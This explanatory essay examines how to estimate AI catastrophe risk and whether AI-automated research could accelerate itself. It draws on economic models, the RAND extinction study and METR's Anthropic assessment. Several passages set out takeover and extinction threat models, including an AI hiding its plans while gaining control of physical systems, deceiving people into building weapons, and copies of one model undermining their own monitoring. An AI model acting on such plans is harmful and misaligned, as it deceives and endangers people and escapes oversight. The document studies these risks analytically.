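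Analysts can draw the five steps to an AI catastrophe as a tree, but they have failure data for few of its branches. Common causes of failure could also matter a great deal. If a company uses copies of one model to do its research, check the results and watch for sabotage, a single flaw could undermine all three. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, people regain control only after they cut the link between copies of Agent-4.

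### Asteroids, and why their risk is easier to estimate

No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, but astronomers can estimate how often one of a given size will hit the Earth from the frequency of smaller impacts. Each year, sensors detect several small asteroids exploding in the upper atmosphere with the energy of at least 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Each tenfold increase in energy makes an impact roughly eight times rarer. The explosion that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908 was about 10 million tonnes, or four tenfold increases above 1,000, which suggests that an impact at least that large happens about once in 1,000 years.

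Astronomers can check this extrapolation by counting craters on the Moon and asteroids in the sky. They also know that a large asteroid follows the same laws of motion as a small one, and that its energy depends on its mass and speed. For the largest asteroids, they can often calculate whether a particular one is on course to hit Earth, which is more informative than a general rate.

Extrapolating in the same way from chatbots that threaten users to systems that seize power assumes that the larger event would be a bigger version of the smaller one, which we do not know. It also assumes the long middle stretch between them that Barnett and colleagues expect, so it cannot settle their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a sharp line.

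### Scenarios for planning

The British government uses scenarios mainly to prepare for emergencies. For each serious risk on its national register, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event they consider plausible after discounting highly unlikely variations. They estimate its likelihood separately. A hospital can use the scenario to plan for a certain number of patients, or a council to plan for a power cut of a certain length. It isn't a prediction, and planners can learn from it even if they expect something milder.

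The choice of scenario can still mislead risk analysts. Britain's 2017 risk register allowed for as many as 750,000 deaths in an influenza pandemic but only about 100 from a newly emerging infectious disease. Officials had prepared mainly for a severe influenza pandemic when Covid-19, a new disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

*AI 2027* could work well as a scenario for worst-case planning. A government could use the theft of OpenBrain's model to test whether a real company would notice such a theft, whom it would tell and who would have the authority to respond. But a worst-case plan usually assumes that somebody will be left to carry it out, so this kind of planning is more useful for the early parts of the story than for the ending in which nearly everyone dies.

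### Can the same story support the opposite conclusion?

Some arguments rely on a scenario without giving its probability. The philosopher Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls these "mere possibility arguments". People use them to argue that we should avoid an action because it could lead to a terrible result, or take it because it could lead to a wonderful one. Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, which people expected either to cure major diseases or to replace humanity with self-copying machines.

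An argument from the mere possibility of disaster can be sound. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. "It might be loaded" is a good enough reason to stop, even though nobody has reason to think it is. But we can make such arguments against almost anything. Nearly every action could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war, and so could doing nothing.

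Hansson proposes two tests. The first is to look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. For example, insect-sized flying robots might help armies attack, but they might also make war less likely by giving countries reliable intelligence about one another. The second is to ask whether the feared result is just as plausible without the action. The worry that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor fails this test, because any useful new technology might do so. The warning about the pistol passes both tests, because pulling the trigger has no benefit that could outweigh a death, and the visitor is in no danger from the gun if he puts it down.

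The first test applies to the claim that AI could kill everyone and that we should therefore not build it, because AI could also save everyone, perhaps by helping to stop an engineered pandemic. Preventing extinction would be important enough to cancel the warning if it were equally plausible, whereas curing one common disease would not. Hansson notes that an equally weighty counterargument defeats the original argument without establishing its opposite, so even then we would not have shown that we should build AI.

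In *AI 2027*, people stay in control only in the ending where the company slows down. But somebody could write an equally coherent story in which it slows down, a more reckless rival overtakes it and everyone dies anyway. The committee therefore cannot decide how to vote from the stories alone. It needs a reason to think one of them is more likely, such as evidence about how far ahead the company is or how much safety researchers could achieve in a few months. Hansson's tests apply only until somebody has evidence of this kind.

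### Allowing for a flawed argument

An argument that gives a probability may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an event assuming the reasoning behind it is sound. The theory could be false, the model could leave something out, or the arithmetic could be wrong.

To allow for this, we consider both cases and weight each by its probability:

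Total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Somebody can think an argument for AI catastrophe is probably wrong and still have good reason to worry about catastrophe. Suppose the argument, if sound, would imply a 90% risk. We think it has a 20% chance of being sound, and we would put the risk at 1% if it is flawed. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, the argument is sound in 200, and 180 of those end in catastrophe. It is flawed in the other 800, and eight of those end in catastrophe. The total is 188 worlds, which makes the overall risk about 19%.

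The same rule applies to reassuring arguments. Ord and colleagues used it to test the argument that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, after some people feared that the particle accelerator might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one). Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is. The total probability of disaster is then about one in 10 billion, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed. That is still tiny, but it is a million trillion trillion times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

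An AI company's safety argument could have the same weakness. The table compares a reassuring argument with the alarming one, using two assumptions about the risk if each argument is flawed.

| Argument | Risk if sound | Chance it is sound | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 90% | 20% | 1% | 19% |
| Alarming | 90% | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| Reassuring | One in a million | 95% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
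| Reassuring | One in a million | 95% | 2% | 0.1% |

For the alarming argument, making the last assumption ten times worse raises the total by less than half. The total depends mostly on the 20% chance assigned to the argument being sound. If that chance were only 2%, the first total would fall from 19% to about 3%. For the reassuring argument, the same change raises the total almost exactly tenfold, so the total depends mostly on how dangerous the system would be if the company had overlooked something.

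The rule is correct, but it cannot supply these inputs. Anyone who says that an argument must have "at least" a 20% chance of being sound needs to support that claim, and as with Chalmers's argument, the support has to come from the premises. Finding a flaw also does not show that the truth lies in the opposite direction. Lewis and colleagues found serious mistakes in the reactor study but could not say whether its estimate was too high or too low.

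### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team looked for a counterexample involving nuclear war, engineered disease or changes to the climate.

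The team did not find a convincing scenario in which an AI caused human extinction through nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and resulting cold would probably leave survivors. Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, more than enough to rebuild the population, but the team thought an AI might be able to kill even more. It would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI might do so by deliberately releasing industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, if it could hide their production for long enough.

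The RAND researchers concluded that extinction would be extremely difficult to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its plans, and keep running after society collapsed. In a fault tree, these would be four conditions that must all hold. The team did not estimate their probabilities, but anyone can watch for signs that one is becoming easier to meet. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers did not recommend shutting down AI research but called for stronger safety measures and planning. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that they thought AI could cause considerable devastation if people gave it harmful instructions, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

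This was a good way to use scenarios, because the results could have contradicted the researchers' expectations, and partly did. Their failure to find a nuclear extinction scenario is also more informative than another frightening story would have been, because they could compare the number of warheads with the size of the planet. The scenarios they did find show only that extinction is possible.

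Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had already taken control would have billions of years to finish killing everyone. It could set part of the population against the rest, or order people to make weapons under a false pretext. This weakens the reassurance that isolated survivors would recover, which assumes that nothing is hunting them. But the objection assumes that the AI has already taken control, and the dispute about AI is largely over whether it could. RAND's question was about extinction, which is narrower than catastrophe, because a permanent loss of human control would be a catastrophe even if everyone survived.

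### Separating the writers from the underwriters

Under an American law on terrorism insurance, insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the south-west. This detail makes the event less likely, but it lets an insurer work out which buildings the cloud would reach and how many people would be at work in them.

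In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing this regularly for AI. They worry most about disasters that nobody has thought of, since analysts cannot give a probability to an event they have not listed. In their procedure, an agency writes a detailed scenario, including who does what and where a different action would have prevented the disaster. Underwriters, people experienced in pricing risks, then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their figures with estimates for disasters that have occurred, publishes the result and starts on another scenario.

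The basic calculation of expected loss multiplies an event's frequency by the loss it would cause. If underwriters expect a $50 billion disaster once in 1,000 years, it adds $50 million a year to the expected loss. Someone with a 20% chance of thinking of that disaster would, on average, leave out $40 million of that annual figure. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that people who do not speculate will underestimate the risk.

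That conclusion depends on the underwriters being right. The paper measures the other person's error against the underwriters' own estimates, and assumes that the underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no reality check" when the disaster has not occurred. The terrorism exercise is also only a partial precedent, because it mainly estimates how much an attack would cost if it happened, while for AI the frequency is harder to estimate.

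The case for keeping scenario writers and underwriters separate is stronger. In Tetlock's experiments, experts who worked through scenarios came to think all of them more likely. An underwriter who did not write the scenario may find it easier to say its probability is close to zero. The AI Futures Project's team wrote both *AI 2027* and most of the supporting forecasts. Under the *Dark Speculation* procedure, other people would have estimated the probability of the whole scenario.

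Separating the underwriters from the writers does not help if both groups share the same fears. One greatly exaggerated estimate could raise the total enough for a regulator to ban a technology, especially early on, when there are few other estimates to balance it. Carpenter and colleagues therefore warn regulators not to adopt the strictest response just because an exercise has produced a story about the end of the world. They also want these exercises to consider how people would fight back.

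Unlike caesium, a hostile AI could read the published scenarios and choose a plan that nobody had imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, but then outsiders could not check them, and the reactor study shows how much outside checking can find.

### When to trust the number

A scenario can be useful before anyone trusts an estimate of its probability. While tracing paths to a meltdown, Rasmussen's team found that a problem with certain valves was the largest contributor to the risk in one type of reactor, and engineers dealt with it in the affected plants. Lewis and colleagues recommended that, where data are lacking, analysts use the trees to map how accidents could unfold, state the limits of what is known, and give at most upper and lower bounds on the probability. A bound may be enough for a government to decide on a cheap precaution, since that can be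 worth taking even when the probability is low.

Lewis and colleagues set demanding conditions for relying on a single risk figure. The parts need failure data, or at least estimates from people with long experience of them. Analysts must allow for common causes of failure and carry every uncertainty through to the final answer. Nobody can list every possible accident, but analysts should be able to give reasonable assurance that the missing ones add little to the total risk. Outsiders must also be able to follow the calculation, which Lewis and colleagues found very difficult in the reactor study.

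They also criticised the study's summary, which most policymakers and members of the public read, for saying too little about the uncertainty. Estimates of AI risk often reach the public with even less detail, as a single percentage with no range and no explanation of how the forecaster arrived at it. An analyst who drew a tree of the five steps to an AI catastrophe could now attach measurements to some parts of the first step, the automation of AI research. Most of the later branches would have wide ranges or no numbers.

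## Whether AI research done by AI would feed on itself

If AI did all the research that improves AI, each improvement would strengthen the research behind the next one, but the easy improvements would also run out. Good's argument did not establish which effect would be stronger. Economists have modeled the two effects, so people who disagree about an intelligence explosion can now express their disagreement as different estimates of a number in the model.

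Most of them study a version in which AI companies get no more chips and improve only their software, meaning training methods, data and the tools built around a model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains why this version is especially worrying. It could happen within months because nobody would have to build chip factories first, and rules based on how much hardware a company owns might not catch it.

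### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones, who later calculated how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI, published the model in 1995 to describe growth in the whole economy. Applied to AI, it relates two quantities. Software efficiency, *A*, doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Research effort, *R*, combines researchers with the computing power they use for experiments. The growth rate of software efficiency, *g*, is then

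*g* = *c* × *R*ᵃ / *A*ᵇ

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, which was one of Thorstad's objections. The returns to research, *r*, are *a* divided by *b*.

While people do the research, *R* grows because companies hire staff and buy chips. If software efficiency grows at a steady rate over the same years, the top and bottom of the fraction must be growing equally fast, and therefore

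*r* = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *R*

*r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once, and we can estimate it from past data. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run. In the simplest version of the model, research input *R* then grows in step with software efficiency *A*, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1 and more time if it is below 1.

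Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second then needs six papers, which two copies write in three months, and the third needs 18, which four copies write in four and a half months. Here *r* is about 0.63 and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, *r* is about 1.7. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. In practice, physical limits would eventually push *r* below 1.

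The transition could be fast even if *r* is below 1. Forethought calculates that with an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. People would have to deal with that improvement just as AI had become able to do the work of its own developers.

### An estimate from OpenAI's growth

Ho and Whitfill applied the model to OpenAI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which they wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. They used continuously compounded annual growth rates: about 1.1 for the efficiency of language-model software (a factor of 3 a year), about 1.3 for OpenAI's spending on computing power (a factor of 3.7), and about 0.85 for its staff (a factor of 2.3).

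To combine computing power and staff into one measure of effort, they had to decide how much each counts. In a competitive market, a company that spends its money well will keep buying each input until an extra dollar on either brings the same progress, so its budget reveals the weights. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research computing and $700 million on salaries, which gives computing power a weight of 59%. A fuller accounting gives about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill settled on two-thirds. Research effort therefore grew at

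⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15

and *r* is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. That is so close to 1 that a small error in any input could put it on the other side.

But this figure covers years when OpenAI was buying many more chips. If the number of chips were fixed, better software would increase only the labour, which has a weight of one-third, so a thousand times as many AI researchers would produce only ten times as much research effort. To correct for this, Ho and Whitfill multiply *r* by one-third, which gives about 0.32.

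The table shows how much the result would change with other inputs. The last row uses software progress of tenfold a year, the highest estimate collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

| Assumption | *r* | *r* with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's central inputs | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Computing power has a weight of 59% | 0.99 | 0.40 |
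| Computing power has a weight of 75% | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.0 | 0.67 |

None of these changes brings the corrected figure up to 1. That would take an uncorrected *r* of about 3.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting published papers. This gave central values of *r* above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models, though the ranges were very wide. Multiplying by one-third brings those central values below 1 too. Whether that correction is right therefore matters more than whether research effort is measured by papers or by OpenAI's accounts.

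### What both estimates miss

Counts of research effort can leave out people whose ideas researchers use. Language models commonly use "residual connections", which owe much to work on computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. OpenAI's accounts likewise leave out the university research that inspires its staff. Ho and Whitfill think effort in universities has grown more slowly than in companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise *r*. If the wider pool of effort had grown at 0.8 a year instead of 1.15, for example, *r* would be about 1.4. The correction for fixed chips would still reduce that to less than 0.5.

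The OpenAI calculation also assumes that software has improved at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this weak, partly because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may have marked an acceleration. Epoch AI later found that three of four measures of AI capabilities sped up around that time. If software progress was accelerating while effort grew steadily, the true *r* is higher than the simple ratio. However, capabilities can also improve faster because companies spend more on training, or because of a new technique that gives a one-time gain.

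A third problem is that the model places no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough of them, it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds this limit. In his version, the outcome depends on how quickly people or AI systems could improve the tools for dividing up research and recombining the results. If those tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual result stands. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than the technology itself, the explosion comes later. If they improve even more slowly, automation might raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

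In Trammell's model, an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, though an *r* below 1 still rules one out. Even so, he thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion. AIs doing research can share code and results instantly, and new copies need no training, but copies of today's AIs share the same blind spots, as copies of the engineer Ava would.

### Forethought's forecast

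Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reaches a higher *r* than Ho and Whitfill do. It starts from data on image recognition and makes five adjustments.

| Consideration | *r* after including it |
|---|---|
| Growth in training efficiency compared with growth in the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
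| Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines on which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The fourth row contains the main disagreement. Forethought cuts *r* by a quarter because computing power is fixed, whereas Ho and Whitfill cut it by two-thirds. Using their cut in Forethought's sequence, with the rest of the method unchanged, gives a final *r* of about 0.5. Applying Forethought's two upward adjustments to Ho and Whitfill's 0.32 raises it to about 0.9. Either estimate can therefore move most of the way to the other without new data. The doubling in the second row is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5.

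Forethought treats *r* as uncertain, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and simulates what would happen after AI fully automated AI research. It assumes the company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

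The chance that progress would accelerate at all is also about 60%, which follows almost directly from the range Forethought chose. Forethought spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, and 58% of that scale lies above 1. If both ends of the range were half as high, the chance would be 27%.

The forecast of three years of progress in one year is less sensitive to *r*, because much of it comes from the initial jump in speed. Forethought's central guess is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast. Since it attributes half of past progress to software, that pace would deliver four years of overall progress in a year if it held steady. The evidence for the jump includes a survey of five researchers, whose estimates for overall progress ranged from twice to 20 times the normal speed. Weaker AI might also have made the easiest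 improvements before full automation arrived, though Forethought found similar results when it modelled a gradual build-up.

How long an explosion could last depends on how far software can improve. Forethought guesses that training the first fully automated systems would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in learning over a lifetime, and that software could become even more efficient than the brain. Its range for the total possible improvement is from a millionfold to ten million billionfold, which it calls a massive uncertainty, and it says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

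### Whether labour can replace computing power

People who doubt that an intelligence explosion could run on fixed chips point out that machine learning is an experimental field, so even a million brilliant researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Economists have studied a similar problem in other industries, where adding workers without adding machines eventually stops raising output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies their estimates to AI. These estimates imply that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, using today's chips, could speed up software progress by between two and 100 times, with an estimate from American manufacturing giving about six times.

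Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. AI researchers could also choose better experiments, end failing ones early and test ideas on smaller models. As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments.

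A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, but software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that a shortage of large experiments does not strictly limit software progress, but weaker evidence that it does not partly limit it, since the number of researchers also rose in that decade and may have hidden some of the effect. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a very large explosion, in which effective training computation increases 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

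Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how readily these companies switch between labour and computing power when their relative prices change. If this measure, called the elasticity of substitution, is above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds progress back however much labour there is. With a value below 1, their model produces an intelligence explosion only if ideas get easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have caused one on their own, which they consider implausible.

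The same 27 observations led to two opposite answers about whether computing power and researchers' labour can replace each other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it. On the simplest reading, this suggests that the two can replace each other, and the estimate was 2.58. But if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, each experiment became more expensive as those models grew. Companies kept paying for them anyway, which suggests that more labour could not replace them. On this reading the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

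Both estimates have weaknesses. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in another way, the higher estimate fell below 1, to 0.89. For the lower estimate, they lacked data on research computing, so they assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Research computing then cannot vary separately from training computing, so once the calculation controls for the size of training runs, only staff numbers are left to produce a result. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. These results are therefore little reason to become much more or less confident that AI research done by AI would feed on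 itself.

### The 2026 model

Whitfill and eight other economists and researchers, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, published a broader model in July 2026 and revised it in September. It doesn't have to treat AI as a number of extra staff. In this model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of these three links, multiplied together, exceed 1.

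They take the return to research effort to be 1, based on data much like Ho and Whitfill's. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate the link from algorithms to capability at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

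To see whether models were doing this, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

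The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and a gain on engineers' tasks is larger than the gain in research effort as a whole. If labour had a weight of one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the 9% gain per point would shrink to about 3%. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the total gain was 1.5-fold after the first ten points and fourfold after all 16, the last six points brought about 18% each, enough to pass the threshold. The threshold would also fall to about 7% if software efficiency were growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, unless research effort had also been growing faster than assumed. It may have been, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

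The model shows what to measure, but the measurements are too rough to tell which side of the line AI research is on. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how more capable AI affects the rate of algorithmic progress. The calculation also predates METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic.

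Even a real acceleration could stop early because of the kinds of bottlenecks and limits that Thorstad described. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" and think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow skills whose results a computer can easily check, such as coding and mathematics. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. Chalmers left open how closely the abilities that could cause a catastrophe are linked to the ability that improves itself, and if these arguments are right, the link may be weak.

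However, real companies will probably keep buying chips. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback loop adds to the software loop. An acceleration could therefore sustain itself even if software improvements alone were not enough, though it would presumably be slower because someone has to manufacture the chips.

### Experiments that would help

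*When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did not agree on how quickly AI research would be automated or how important that would be. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing statistics, and that experiments would now teach them more.

One of their proposals is to assign computing budgets to researchers at random and measure how much each group improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour. Suppose a company gives some teams ten times as many AI researchers as others but the same number of chips. If labour has a weight of one-third, the larger teams should have about 2.2 times the effective research effort. A much larger advantage would suggest that labour can replace computing power, and should raise our estimate of the chance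 of an explosion. If the extra researchers made almost no difference, we should lower it. The leading AI companies have the staff and chips to do this, but it would be expensive, though less so with AI workers in place of people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, although their answers would again be judgements.

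A university could run the same trial on small models, but its findings might not apply to large ones. Ho and Whitfill therefore also want to test whether improvements discovered in small training runs still work in very large ones. If they usually do, automated researchers could experiment with little compute, and a fixed supply of chips would hold them back less. That would make an explosion more likely, while finding that the improvements usually disappear would make it less likely. Only a handful of companies can afford the final test, because it requires a training run as large as those used to train the best models.

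Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others in which algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Gains that appear mainly at large scale would be hard to continue without more chips. But researchers may have found those gains because they were working with ever larger machines, and might find others if they were limited to the machines they already had. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, but predicting how one design will scale is probably easier than finding out which of many new designs will turn out best.

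It is also unclear how much of what economists call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new methods on both old and new data, and compare all four combinations. If the new data accounted for most of the gain, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely, since better algorithms alone would achieve less. But AI can also filter data, write new problems and check answers, so this result would be weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. If most of the gain came from the new methods, that would be evidence for an explosion. Independent researchers could run this experiment with small public models, but AI companies would have to test their own recent data.

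Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, such as making a small language model train faster. At some size, extra agents will mostly duplicate each other's work. An explosion becomes more likely if better coordination tools quickly raise that size, and less likely if they hardly raise it. Organisations outside the leading companies could run this test if they could pay for enough agents.

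A company that has just finished a new model could run the most direct test of the link that Whitfill and Cunningham find most uncertain. It could give the new model to a randomly chosen group of its researchers, keep the rest on the previous model, and compare the two groups' progress. A gain well above 15% for each point on the index would suggest that the loop had become strong enough to sustain itself, if the other two links are as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimate. Outsiders could check those two links as well if companies published how fast their algorithms were improving and how they divided research spending among staff, experiments and AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share spent on AI workers.

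## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

AI companies rarely publish the figures economists need to tell whether AI research has become self-reinforcing. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic let METR look at many of these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, and it led several forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier.

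### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time workers studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The team saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that it neither asked to try those models nor had the chance to.

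The main measurement METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward, and the result depends on which analysis is used.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
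| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence too | About twice, though 1.3 or three times would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have made nearly two years of its former progress in one. The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not, for example, the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumption about how the difficulty of the tests is distributed can move the estimate from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

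METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's scores would be the better guide.

It also matters whether progress became steadily faster or jumped once, because a single jump could come from one unusually good model and might not happen again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. That reading is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included, because they stayed on the steeper line. METR plotted them by the date when most Anthropic employees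 could use them.

A one-time jump combined with a faster pace also fits METR's data. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, and found that the later pace was about 1.6 times the earlier one. The lines were dprkay's choice and rest on few points, so they do not refute METR's estimate, but they show that part of the apparent doubling could be a one-time gain.

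All these figures concern tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. A model can improve faster at these than at real work. In March 2026, METR reported that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a well-known coding benchmark. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the tests in the index, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

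### How much of the increase came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues based their November forecast on that figure. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast and AI accounted for half of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.15 times the old rate.

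The 80% is a judgement about competing explanations. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was the main factor by October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this point and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

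The interviews support both sides. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. AI could plausibly speed up research this way. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

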